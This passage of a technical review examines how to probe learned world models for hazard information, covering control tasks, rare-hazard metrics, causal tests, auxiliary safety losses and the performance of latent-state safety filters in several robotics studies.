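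Maes and colleagues used linear and nonlinear probes on LeWorldModel's latent states for the cube task. The correlation between the probe's output and the true value was above 0.99 for the cube's position with either probe. For the cube's rotation about the vertical axis, it was 0.06 with the linear probe and 0.16 with the nonlinear one. For the speed of the arm's joints, it was 0.10 and 0.39. Probes on the much larger representation from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, gave 0.76 and 0.85 for joint speed, so the images contained clues about speed that neither probe could recover from LeWorldModel's latent states.

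A successful probe shows that the code contains the information, in a form this kind of probe can use, for situations like those in the probe's training data. It doesn't show that the latent dynamics use the information, as the drag example in PokeWorld showed, or guarantee good planning. In Two-Room, the agent's position was as easy to read from LeWorldModel as from another model that planned better.

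A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the encoder may have dropped the information or stored it in a form the probe can't decode, or the probe may have had too few examples. A nonlinear probe and more data help narrow down the cause, and a probe trained on the raw sensor readings can show whether they contained the information in the first place.

### Control tasks

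A probe with enough capacity can also succeed by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a representation preserves all the information in its input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from a language model's representations. Their *control task* gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same each time the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the one assigned to each word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

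| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only slightly more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but memorized far more, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. Shrinking the network made it more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

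A hazard probe can rely on which corridor it is given, much as a text probe can rely on which word it is given. Suppose a log covers 50 corridors and most of the hazards happened in five of them. A probe that identifies the corridor by its wallpaper will predict hazards fairly well without any information about edges or carts. As a control, an engineer can shuffle the hazard labels among the transitions within each corridor. Every corridor keeps its hazard rate, so a probe that uses only the wallpaper scores about the same on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

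*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this type of control to language models by shuffling labels among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. It scores probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. All 50 probes on the main layers scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

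### When one transition in a hundred is a hazard

In a test set of 10,000 transitions with 100 hazards, a probe that labels every transition "safe" is right 99% of the time. The table compares it with two hypothetical probes that detect hazards.

| | Always "safe" | Cautious probe | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards found, out of 100 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 | 0 | 495 | 20 |
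| Accuracy | 99.0% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50.0% | 92.5% | 79.9% |
| Precision | no alarms | 15.4% | 75.0% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of hazards that the probe detects and the share of safe transitions that it classifies as safe. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real. The useless probe has higher accuracy than the cautious one. The cautious probe detects 30 more hazards than the strict one and raises 475 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a missed hazard is more than about 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

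A probe's calibration needs a separate check. Engineers often train a probe on equal numbers of hazards and safe transitions so that it doesn't ignore the hazards, but its probabilities are then correct only if half of all transitions are hazards. If the actual rate is 1%, the probe's odds must be divided by 99. An output of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 11, or about 8%. A safety filter that used the uncorrected number would brake far too often.

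Rare hazards also make the test imprecise. If the test set contains 20 hazards and the probe finds 18, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 70% to 97%. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so an engineer should assign each episode entirely to either training or testing.

### Probing two Atari world models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete tokens, arranged in a 4-by-4 grid, and predicts later tokens with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by removing noise in steps. Zhang used 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the game's memory. These are the $R^2$ values for Breakout, from the best layer of each model:

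| Features and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |
| Untrained model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |

The paddle scores are no evidence of learning, because a probe on the raw pixels locates the paddle just as well. The ball is a better test, because probes on raw pixels and on an untrained model do worse than guessing its average position. But for the ball's horizontal position, a probe on the part of IRIS that compresses single images scored 0.83, and a probe on the transformer that predicts the future scored only 0.85.

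Losing the ball is the main hazard in Breakout. The ball's vertical position, which shows how soon it will reach the paddle, was the hardest quantity to read. In Pong, which has a simpler scene, both models' best scores for the ball's position were at least 0.95.

A failed linear probe can be very misleading about what a layer represents. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout had an $R^2$ of −0.27, but a nonlinear probe had an $R^2$ of 0.91.

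### Editing the latent state

Zhang then tested whether IRIS uses this information by moving its hidden state $h$ along the probe's direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the size of the push. The correlation between $\alpha$ and the resulting change in predicted token probabilities was about 0.97 for the paddle and for both coordinates of the ball. At $\alpha = 40$, pushing along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushing along the ball's.

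Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. A larger edit in almost any direction is likely to disturb the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also didn't check whether the predicted ball moved to where the edit should have put it. The reported interventions cover one layer of IRIS in one game.

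In *Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026), a linear probe on the recurrent state of a small version of DreamerV3 could detect whether the model had been making large errors for several steps. Removing the probe's direction from the state lowered the probe's score far more than removing any of 50 random directions. This result alone reveals little about the model, because removing the direction a probe uses has to change its score. A change in prediction error would be more informative, but the edit did not clearly cause one in any of five training runs.

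A model can also use information that a probe can't find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the tokens for the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those tokens, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) set a stricter test, in which the model must follow the intended course by itself after a single edit. Their world model predicts the motion of two discs in a closed arena from noisy measurements of position and velocity. In each test, they changed one component of one disc's velocity and simulated the true future with and without the change. They calculated a patch to the model's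 192-number hidden state from the current physical state and the requested change, added it once, and let the model run for 12 steps without new observations. Patches confined to four directions in the hidden state were enough to keep the model on the intended course.

Two of three newly trained models passed, with at least 87% of edits succeeding. The third passed only when the original course included a contact. Random patches of the same size failed in all three models. The method failed its controls when the edit changed a disc's position instead of its velocity. That is a problem for testing hazards whose danger depends on position, like the block in the maze. The models had also trained on edited trajectories and received measurements instead of images, which probably made the test easier.

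### Faithful world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether models that solve a task do so by predicting the environment correctly. They call a latent world model *faithful* if it meets two conditions once it has received enough observations:

- **Dynamics equivariance:** $f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$. Predicting a step in latent space gives the same result as taking the step in the environment and encoding what follows.
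- **State sufficiency:** if two latent states are equal, so are the true states behind them.

The balancing robot whose code contains only its parcel's swing meets the first condition but not the second. The second condition is also stricter than necessary for a safety filter, because it rules out even harmless aliasing.

To measure the first condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of an episode, roll the model out for $H$ steps with the recorded actions, and compare the result with the latent state that the encoder computes from the real observations. They call the score *latent rollout consistency*:

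$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

A score of 100% means perfect prediction, and 0% means the prediction is no better than the average latent state. The calculation scores each number in the latent state separately and weights each score by that number's variance. A collapsed model is also easy to predict, so nonlinear probes for the physical state serve as a check on the second condition.

The study tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards and latent prediction without reconstructing images. The three simulated tasks were swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole on a cart, and reaching a target with a two-jointed arm. Some versions of each model received images and others received the true positions and velocities. The table shows results for the pole task. A velocity error of 100% equals the error of a probe trained on shuffled values.

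| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 2.3% |
| DreamerV3 | Images | 63.8% | 9.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Images and true velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images | 29.6% | 11.5% |
| TD-MPC2 | Images and true velocity | 80.8% | 1.9% |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| LeWorldModel | Images | 96.7% | 10.2% |
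| LeWorldModel | Images and true velocity | 99.6% | 1.3% |

The models that learned from images encoded positions about as accurately as the models with the true state, but their velocity errors were much larger, especially at high speeds. When TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received one image at a time instead of three, the velocity error rose to about 130%. Such errors would be dangerous for the delivery robot because its speed determines where it must start braking.

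Supplying the true velocity improved TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel but not DreamerV3, and even the improved models performed worse than those given the true state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found evidence of a second cause by passing the true state through a fixed network that scrambled it without losing information. LeWorldModel still solved the task after one layer of scrambling, but not after two or three. An encoder can therefore receive all the information it needs and still fail to find a representation whose dynamics the model can learn.

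### High reward with poor rollouts

TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 earned high rewards from images even though their 30-step rollouts were inaccurate. To find out how, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed TD-MPC2's reward, value and policy networks and planned with its latent dynamics alone. On the pole task, the version trained on the true state still earned about 900 points, but the version trained on images earned only about 400. The removed networks had compensated for the inaccurate dynamics. They can't do this for a hazard that never affected the reward, so a safety filter for such a hazard would depend on the faulty rollouts.

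On the pole task, LeWorldModel's 10-step predictions from images were 96.7% consistent, but it earned only 151 points, compared with 757 when it received the true state. Swinging the pole up takes longer than the predictions stayed accurate.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also examined a single large TD-MPC2 model that had learned 30 tasks from true states. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and 30-step consistency was −0.11 ($p = 0.56$). On several walking tasks, the model earned nearly maximal reward with a consistency close to zero. With only 30 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.26, so a moderate correlation is still possible, but a strong positive one is very unlikely for this model.

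A model can get a high consistency score while predicting a hazard poorly, because the score gives more weight to parts of the latent state that vary more. If the cart accounts for 1% of the variance in the latent state, a model that always predicts the cart's average state can score 99%. An engineer should also compute the score separately for transitions near hazards.

Longer rollouts can look reliable even as their errors grow. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained five predictors on the latent states of Dreamer-type models and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They found that rollouts from unfamiliar states can drift towards familiar regions of latent space, where the predictors agree again although the error keeps growing. A rollout that starts with a skid could therefore end in ordinary driving, and a filter that checks only for disagreement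 would accept it. The evidence for the drift comes mainly from two-dimensional plots, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations rather than definitive findings.

### What surprise misses

*Surprise* is the difference between what a model predicted and what it then observed. For a latent world model, an engineer can measure surprise as the single-step prediction loss $L_{\text{lat}}$, which needs no labels. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel in three environments and found that its surprise rose significantly when an object suddenly jumped to a random place, but not when the object changed colour. Ignoring colour is useful when the change doesn't matter, as with a repainted cube, but less useful when the change signals a hazard, as with a warning light turning red.

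Surprise depends on how unusual an event is, and a familiar hazard is not surprising. The surprise of an event with predicted probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. If every robot in the log that passed its braking point at full speed fell off the edge, the model predicts the next fall with near certainty, and the surprise is close to zero. A plastic bag that blows through the corridor in one run out of 1,000 produces about 10 bits of surprise. Surprise can also come too late, because the robot's approach looks as expected both before and after the braking point.

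Other monitors that look for departures from the training data have the same weakness. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) notes that engineers can often collect failures during training and use them to improve detection. An unfamiliar hazard can also escape notice, because models that learn the distribution of normal data sometimes assign a high probability to anomalies (*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, 2026).

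### A crossed test for cause

To test whether a world model captures the cause of a hazard, an engineer can use a simulator to replay the same scene with the robot's actual action and with the default. Suppose the robot starts at 0 metres and drives to the 1-metre mark, and the default is to wait. A cart 2 metres wide then rolls across the robot's path. Only the strip of floor that the cart covers differs between the scenes:

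| Strip covered by the cart | Robot drives | Robot waits | Result of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2.5 m | Hit | Safe | Agent-caused hazard |
| −0.5 to 1.5 m | Hit | Hit | Environment-caused hazard |
| 1.5 to 3.5 m | Safe | Safe | No hazard |
| −1.5 to 0.5 m | Safe | Hit | No hazard, because the robot moved away |

Each hazard has a harmless counterpart in which the cart's path is one metre further to the side. The robot, the cart, their speeds and the action taken are the same in all four scenes, so a probe can't get the answer from any of them. If the camera is on the ceiling, the engineer should also shift the robot and the cart together from trial to trial, so that a probe can't rely on the cart's position in the image.

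The action has to stay the same because a probe for cause may only be detecting the action. The recurrent state in Aadithiyan's model receives the previous action directly, and in other models the passing walls can reveal it. Suppose a log contains 200 collisions. In 100 of them the robot was waiting, and these are all environment-caused because waiting is the default. In the other 100 it was driving, and 80 of these are agent-caused. A probe that detects only whether the robot was driving would label 180 of the 200 correctly.

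Among the collisions where the robot was driving, this probe always gives the same answer, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. It also still gets 180 right when the cause labels are shuffled among collisions with the same action, which shows that it tracks the action rather than the cause. Collisions where the robot waited can't help test the probe, because none of them can be agent-caused under this default.

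A probe might also learn cues specific to carts. To check this, the engineer can train it on collisions and falls, then test it on a type of event left out of training, such as spills. Success would be good evidence that the code represents cause in a general way, but failure would be ambiguous because the encoder may not represent spills at all.

Comparing forecasts is a more direct test. The engineer rolls the model out from the same latent state with each action, and a hazard classifier estimates the probability of a hazard in each rollout. Subtracting the probability for waiting from the probability for driving gives the model's estimate of the causal contrast. The correct values for the four scenes, from top to bottom, are 1, 0, 0 and −1. A model that ignores the action gives 0 every time and is right in half of the scenes, so the engineer should report each type of scene separately.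 This failure is realistic, since Xu and colleagues found weak sensitivity to changes in the action in all four released robot world models they examined.

The classifier can also make errors, because it was trained on encoded images and predicted latent states may differ from them. Testing it first on encoded images of the true outcomes helps separate its errors from those of the rollout.

A test should include some events that never affected the reward. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tried to forecast whether an agent playing Sokoban would step on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. Access to the agent's internal activations did not improve the forecast for two types of agent that did not plan with a world model. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignored the tile because it had no effect on the reward.

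### No direct comparison of the three objectives

An experiment could apply this test to reconstruction, latent prediction and contrastive learning, using the same data, encoder and code size for each. Searches of arXiv for preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compares the three objectives on hazards labelled by cause, although one may have appeared elsewhere or used different terms.

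Some studies compare training objectives but don't use labels for cause. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) probes each layer of V-JEPA 2, which learns by latent prediction, and of VideoMAE V2, which reconstructs hidden parts of a video. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) also includes a model that generates video by removing noise. Both studies examine how the models represent physics in video, but not whether they represent what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

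*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* compares reconstruction with a contrastive loss over time in a small experiment. Each observation consists of two informative numbers and 100 random ones that change independently at every step. The contrastive code's error on the informative numbers was about a hundredth of the reconstruction code's. But the informative numbers were the only predictable part of the observation. A box that falls from a shelf without warning would be as unpredictable as the random numbers, so a contrastive loss might discard it too.

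## Training with event and safety signals

The usual training objectives have no term for danger, but engineers can add one as an auxiliary loss. The model must then predict an extra target, which trains the encoder to keep information that helps with that prediction. The target can come from the recordings, for example from sudden changes in the image, or from safety labels that a person, a simulator or another model supplies.

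### Finding events without labels

The Event-Aware World Model, by Peng and colleagues, is a set of additions to existing world models that computes its target from the recordings. It keeps a record of each pixel's usual values, in the form of several bell curves over the logarithm of the pixel's brightness, $L$. For each curve $k$, with mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, it calculates

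$$D_k = \frac{(L-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

An event occurs at the pixel if $D_k$ exceeds 16 for every curve, meaning the new value is more than four standard deviations from all of them. A value that fits only a rarely used curve also counts as an event. For a sensor that outputs a single number, an event is a change between two steps that exceeds a set fraction of the sensor's range.

Another network estimates from the latent states which pixels have an event, and its errors form the event loss. If at least half the pixels in a frame have events, the system treats the frame as a boundary between events, such as a jump to a new scene, and turns off the event loss for that step. Peng and colleagues compare this with people, whose predictions also get worse at such boundaries.

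In the version built on DreamerV3, events also change the weight $w_i$ of each pixel's prediction error $\epsilon_i$:

$$L_o = \sum_i w_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 & \text{if } \alpha < \tfrac12 \text{ and pixel } i \text{ has no event}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a 4-by-4-pixel hazard moves while the rest of a 64-by-64 image stays still, and the error is the same at every pixel. The new weights raise the hazard's share of the total error from 0.39% to 0.78%. They can at most double that share, so any larger benefit must come from the event loss.

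A second version builds on Simulus, a world model that turns observations into tokens. This version gives the event loss a weight of about 50 when events cover 1% of the input and about 2 when they cover a quarter, which favours small events. But Simulus trains its encoder separately from its dynamics, so the event loss improves only the predictions and cannot restore information the encoder has dropped.

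The table gives average scores. The Atari scores use a scale on which random play gets 0 and a human gets 1.

| Test | Base model | Without events | With events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | DreamerV3 | 1.15 | 1.29 |
| 26 Atari games | Simulus | 1.61 | 1.82 |
| Ten hard control tasks | DreamerV3 | 606 | 724 |
| Six control tasks, changed colours | DreamerV3 | 456 | 750 |
| Six control tasks, video backgrounds | DreamerV3 | 343 | 477 |

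The agents in the last two rows had trained on the ordinary versions of the tasks, so these results show that the additions help with unfamiliar scenery. On Atari, DreamerV3 with the additions beat the original DreamerV3 in 19 of the 26 games. One exception was Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, where it scored 0 and the original scored 9.5.

Event prediction accounts for only part of the gain over DreamerV3. The new version also balances its losses with a technique from another system, HarmonyDream, which by itself scored 1.20 on Atari. Peng and colleagues also tested six games with only the event predictor removed, and the average score fell by about 0.4 with either base model. This is better evidence that event prediction helps than the comparison with DreamerV3.

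They had also used these six games to choose the settings, and the settings matter for small objects. In Breakout, the score was 71.8 with the event threshold at 16 and 23.1 at 32, which is below DreamerV3's 26.9. The score fell to 16.3 when pixels without events had no weight.

### Quiet hazards

Events in this system depend on how much the sensor readings change, which is a poor guide to harm. The wax that passes 72°C causes no event in a colour image. An infrared camera might also miss the danger, because the wax warms gradually and the record of usual values adapts to gradual changes in brightness. Similarly, if a thermometer reading must jump by 5% of the thermometer's range to cause an event, wax that warms by 1% per step never causes one, however hot it gets.

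A robot causes no event at the moment it passes its braking point. The closed gate at the end of the corridor never moves, so its pixels get half the usual weight. The event loss can still help indirectly, because to predict where the image will change next, the model has to represent whether the robot will stop at the gate or roll through. This only applies to the few recordings in which the robot reaches the gate.

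Very large changes cause a different problem. When a robot carrying a camera falls off the edge, probably more than half of the image changes at once, so the system classifies the fall as a boundary and switches the event loss off. Turning a corner could have the same effect, so the event loss may often be inactive on a moving robot. A ceiling camera would avoid this because the falling robot fills only a small part of its image.

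An engineer could define an event as the moment the wax passes 72°C. That would work, but the engineer would have to know the hazard in advance, and the event would then be a safety label.

### What an added target can guarantee

In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a best-case result for such a label. Their model is a JEPA with an encoder $E$, latent dynamics $f$ and a small network $P$ trained to compute a chosen quantity $p(o)$ from the latent state. For hazards, $p$ could be 1 if the observation shows a failure and 0 otherwise. The theorem assumes that the current observation and action determine the next observation, and that the losses for $f$ and $P$ reach zero for all observations and actions. Under these assumptions, two observations get different latent states whenever some sequence of actions would lead from them to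 different values of $p$.

To prove this, suppose two observations had the same latent state. With zero prediction loss, any sequence of actions would lead from both through the same latent states, so the network $P$ would give the same output for both at every step. Since its output is always correct, $p$ could never differ between them.

The model therefore needs different latent states for the corridors with the open and closed gates, because driving on leads to a fall in only one of them, even though neither image shows a failure yet.

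Yu and colleagues tested the theorem on images that contain up to eight objects, with actions that add or remove one. The target was 1 for a single chosen number of objects and 0 for all others. If the chosen number is 4, images with two and three objects both have the target 0, but adding an object to each makes their targets differ, so the theorem requires separate latent states for them. The latent states did form nine clusters, one for each count from zero to eight. Training on the target alone produced only three rough groups, and training on latent prediction alone led to total collapse. The clusters sometimes blurred during training, and the published plots show them at their clearest.

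A training target can be useful for safety without describing danger. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) added a loss that trained LeWorldModel to recover the positions and sizes of objects. The test scene contained one ball that the agent controls and another that bounces by itself. Without the added loss, distances between latent states reflected the position of the bouncing ball (a rank correlation of 0.42) but not that of the controlled ball (−0.01). With the loss, the correlations were 0.33 for the bouncing ball and 0.43 for the controlled ball.

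The success rate for moving the controlled ball to a target four steps away rose from 1.1% to 92.4%. With six bouncing balls, it rose from 1.9% to 67.2%. On four standard tasks, where the ordinary model already worked, the gain was only 2 to 5 percentage points. The task was to reach the target without hitting another ball, but Zhu and colleagues counted a trial as a success if the controlled ball ended close enough to the target. The results therefore do not show how many collisions the better latent states prevented.

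### Costs, rules and example images

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gave DreamerV3 an extra output that predicts the *cost* of each step, a number the environment returns when the agent does something unsafe. Because the cost is separate from the reward, the model has to represent a hazard even if the hazard never affects the reward.

One version of SafeDreamer uses the predicted costs to plan. It rolls out many action sequences over $H$ steps and scales up the predicted cost $\hat c$ to a whole episode of $T$ steps:

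$$\hat C = \frac{T}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \hat c_t$$

If enough action sequences stay below a cost limit, the planner chooses among them by reward. Otherwise it chooses by lowest cost. Scaling the cost of a rollout to the length of an episode makes the planner strict, since one unit of cost in a 15-step rollout counts as about 67 over a 1,000-step episode. (The full formula also discounts later costs.) Another version, for robots that have no time to plan, trains a policy in advance and subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward.

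SafeDreamer kept safety violations close to zero on several tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated safety problems, including tasks where its only input was camera images. But it learned about violations by committing them, which is acceptable in a simulator and much less acceptable in a real workplace.

Some rules, such as making way for an ambulance, are hard to write as a cost function. In *LSRE*, Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, judge every tenth frame of simulated driving, and assumed its judgment held for the next nine frames. They trained a small classifier to reproduce these judgments from the latent state of a recurrent world model. The classifier took about 9 milliseconds per frame, compared with almost 3 seconds for a vision-language model reached over the internet. It can also score 50-step rollouts.

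The tests covered ambulances and other emergency vehicles, construction zones and school buses. In familiar settings, the classifier labeled 89.5% of frames correctly and found 94.4% of the unsafe ones. The vision-language model labeled 94.1% correctly and found 90.4% of the unsafe ones. With only ten training clips per setting, the classifier's accuracy was 81.3%.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the classifier raised the alarm about 1.5 seconds before the danger began in the emergency-vehicle scenes and about 3 seconds before in the others. These early warnings are hard to tell from false alarms, and the paper counts the same alarms as early warnings in one table and as errors in the other. The published accuracy and recall imply that in the familiar emergency-vehicle scenes the classifier flagged about 25% of the safe frames, while the vision-language model flagged under 2%. Each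 10-second clip was safe for 5.4 seconds on average, so warnings 1.5 seconds early would account for about as many safe frames as the classifier flagged.

In half an hour of normal driving, the false alarm rate was 8.3%, and it dropped to 1.0% when the system ignored small fluctuations in the score. But that driving included none of the three kinds of scene, so a classifier that flags every school bus as a danger, stopped or not, could do well on all these tests.

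*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user specify what to avoid by providing an image of it. The system encodes the image as $z_c$ and treats every latent state that is too similar to $z_c$ as a failure. The safety filter trains on rollouts in which $z_c$ encodes a random image from the training data, so it can handle a new image without further training.

Similarity between the world model's own latent states turned out to be a bad measure. In a simulation, a car had to stay away from the place shown in an image. With the original latent states, the filter judged 48% of the unsafe situations to be safe. Agrawal and colleagues then trained a small network, the *projector*, to map latent states to a space where similarity reflects the distance between positions. This reduced the figure to 8%. (The paper calls these errors false positives. Its other figures imply that "positive" means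 safe, since about 78% of situations are positive.)

The projector is useful for measuring similarity but discards other information. The filter kept the car safe in 50% of trials when it received only projected states, compared with 92% with the original states. The projector had preserved the car's position but lost its heading, which matters for steering away. A representation trained on one safety measure can therefore lack information needed to act on that measure.

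AnySafe also worked on a real robot arm sweeping candy across a table. When the image showed a forbidden region between two familiar ones, AnySafe detected the danger, but three filters trained for fixed regions did not.

### How much a latent state forces a filter to refuse

In their maze experiment, Mootz and colleagues compare three ways to train with safety labels: training a classifier on a finished world model, adding the labels to the world model's own training loss, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone.

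To compare the resulting latent states, they use the overlap, the share of safe transitions that have a hazard in their group. With $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards in *cell* $j$, a group of transitions with similar latent states and actions, it equals

$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the logged hazards must refuse every cell with $b_j \ge 1$, including all $a_j$ safe transitions in that cell. It therefore refuses at least a share $D_0$ of the safe transitions. A filter that refuses only these cells reaches $D_0$, so no higher lower bound is possible.

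A cell counts in full toward the overlap if it contains even one hazard. A cell with 1,000 safe transitions and one hazard adds as much as one with 1,000 safe transitions and 500 hazards. The overlap is therefore a strict measure, since engineers usually let a filter miss a small share of hazards.

### Three encoders in one maze

In the maze, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped corridor that contains the block. Each action is five pushes, and if the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if the pushes, or braking straight after them, make the ball touch a wall or the block. The data come from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and Mootz and colleagues used 1,600 of these episodes for training.

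All three encoders receive the current and the previous camera image, the difference between them, and the ball's position and velocity.

- The *planner's encoder* belongs to a world model trained without safety labels, on predicting the next latent state and on endpoint inverse dynamics. Its latent state has 192 numbers.
- The *jointly trained encoder* has the same design and the same losses, plus a loss for predicting the safety label from the latent state and the action.
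- The *safety encoder* is a smaller network of a different type. It learns only from the safety labels and from a measure of braking time. Its latent state has 20 numbers, four of which are simply the ball's position and velocity.

Mootz and colleagues trained the same kind of small classifier for each latent state and used conformal calibration to set its threshold so that the filter would accept about 2% of hazards. The two scenes in each of the 600 pairs differ only in the block's position, so the pairs test whether the latent state includes the block.

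| | Planner's encoder | Jointly trained | Safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs with both scenes in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |

The planner's encoder discarded information about the block despite its inverse dynamics loss. The safety encoder received the same images and kept that information, so the images contained it.

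An overlap of 0.96 is close to the worst possible value. The 100 groups of latent states and nine groups of actions form 900 cells, so the 96,000 training transitions average about 107 per cell. If hazards were scattered at random, the chance that a cell of that size contained none would be about three in a billion, and the overlap would be practically 1. The planner's latent state contains some information about hazards, since its classifier could accept 70% of safe actions, but that information concerns the walls and the ball.

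All three filters accept about 2% of hazards overall, as the calibration intends, but the row for block hazards shows that the planner's filter accepts 15% of the hazards that exist only because of the block. It still meets the overall target because most hazards involve walls. If a person stood in the corridor instead of the block, the 2% average would understate the risk to them.

Adding the labels made the block's effect on the jointly trained encoder's latent state about 900 times as large as in the planner's encoder, but still too small to be of much use to the classifier. The median distance between the two scenes of a pair, relative to the distance between hazardous scenes from different pairs, was 0.000012 for the planner's encoder, 0.011 for the jointly trained one and 0.88 for the safety encoder.

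This is consistent with the theorem by Yu and colleagues, which applies only when both losses reach zero. A label loss of zero would have required the latent state to separate the two scenes of each pair. The maze result shows that ordinary training can fall far short of that.

### From fewer refusals to more goals

Mootz and colleagues then let the planner steer the ball with each filter in turn, using the original world model throughout. In 109 of the 150 episodes, the ball could reach the goal without having to get past the block. Goals reached are given as a share of these 109 episodes, and contacts as a share of all 150.

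| Filter | Goals reached | Episodes ending at a wall | Episodes ending at the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| True state, including the block's position | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner's encoder | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained encoder | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety encoder, the planner reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer contacts. The filters that used the planner's encoder and the jointly trained encoder were so cautious that the ball often got stuck before the goal. However, fewer of their episodes ended in a contact, about 4% and 1% respectively, compared with about 7% for the safety encoder. Part of this difference arises because a ball that keeps moving toward the goal has more chances to hit something than one that is stuck.

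The calibration guarantee applies to a single hazardous proposal from the same distribution as the logged hazards, so it does not guarantee a contact rate of 2%. If a planner proposes 20 hazards in an episode and the filter independently misses each with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one miss is 33%. The planner's proposals also differ from the random actions in the log, and Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to such proposals for future work.

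### Was it the labels or the network?

The experiment clearly shows that the planner's encoder lost information about the block. It is less clear why the safety encoder did so much better than the jointly trained one. The two differ in their training losses, but also in network type, latent state size and the direct copy of the ball's position and velocity. The safety encoder also learned to predict braking time. A fairer test would train the same network with and without the world model's losses.

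The label loss had a weight of one in every run. A higher weight might have made the jointly trained encoder keep information about the block, though possibly with worse predictions. The safety encoder had three training runs, and the other two encoders had one each. All runs used the same simulated maze and the same type of world model. The encoders and classifiers were all trained on an earlier version of the labels that left out contacts during the pushes, but the tests used the corrected version.

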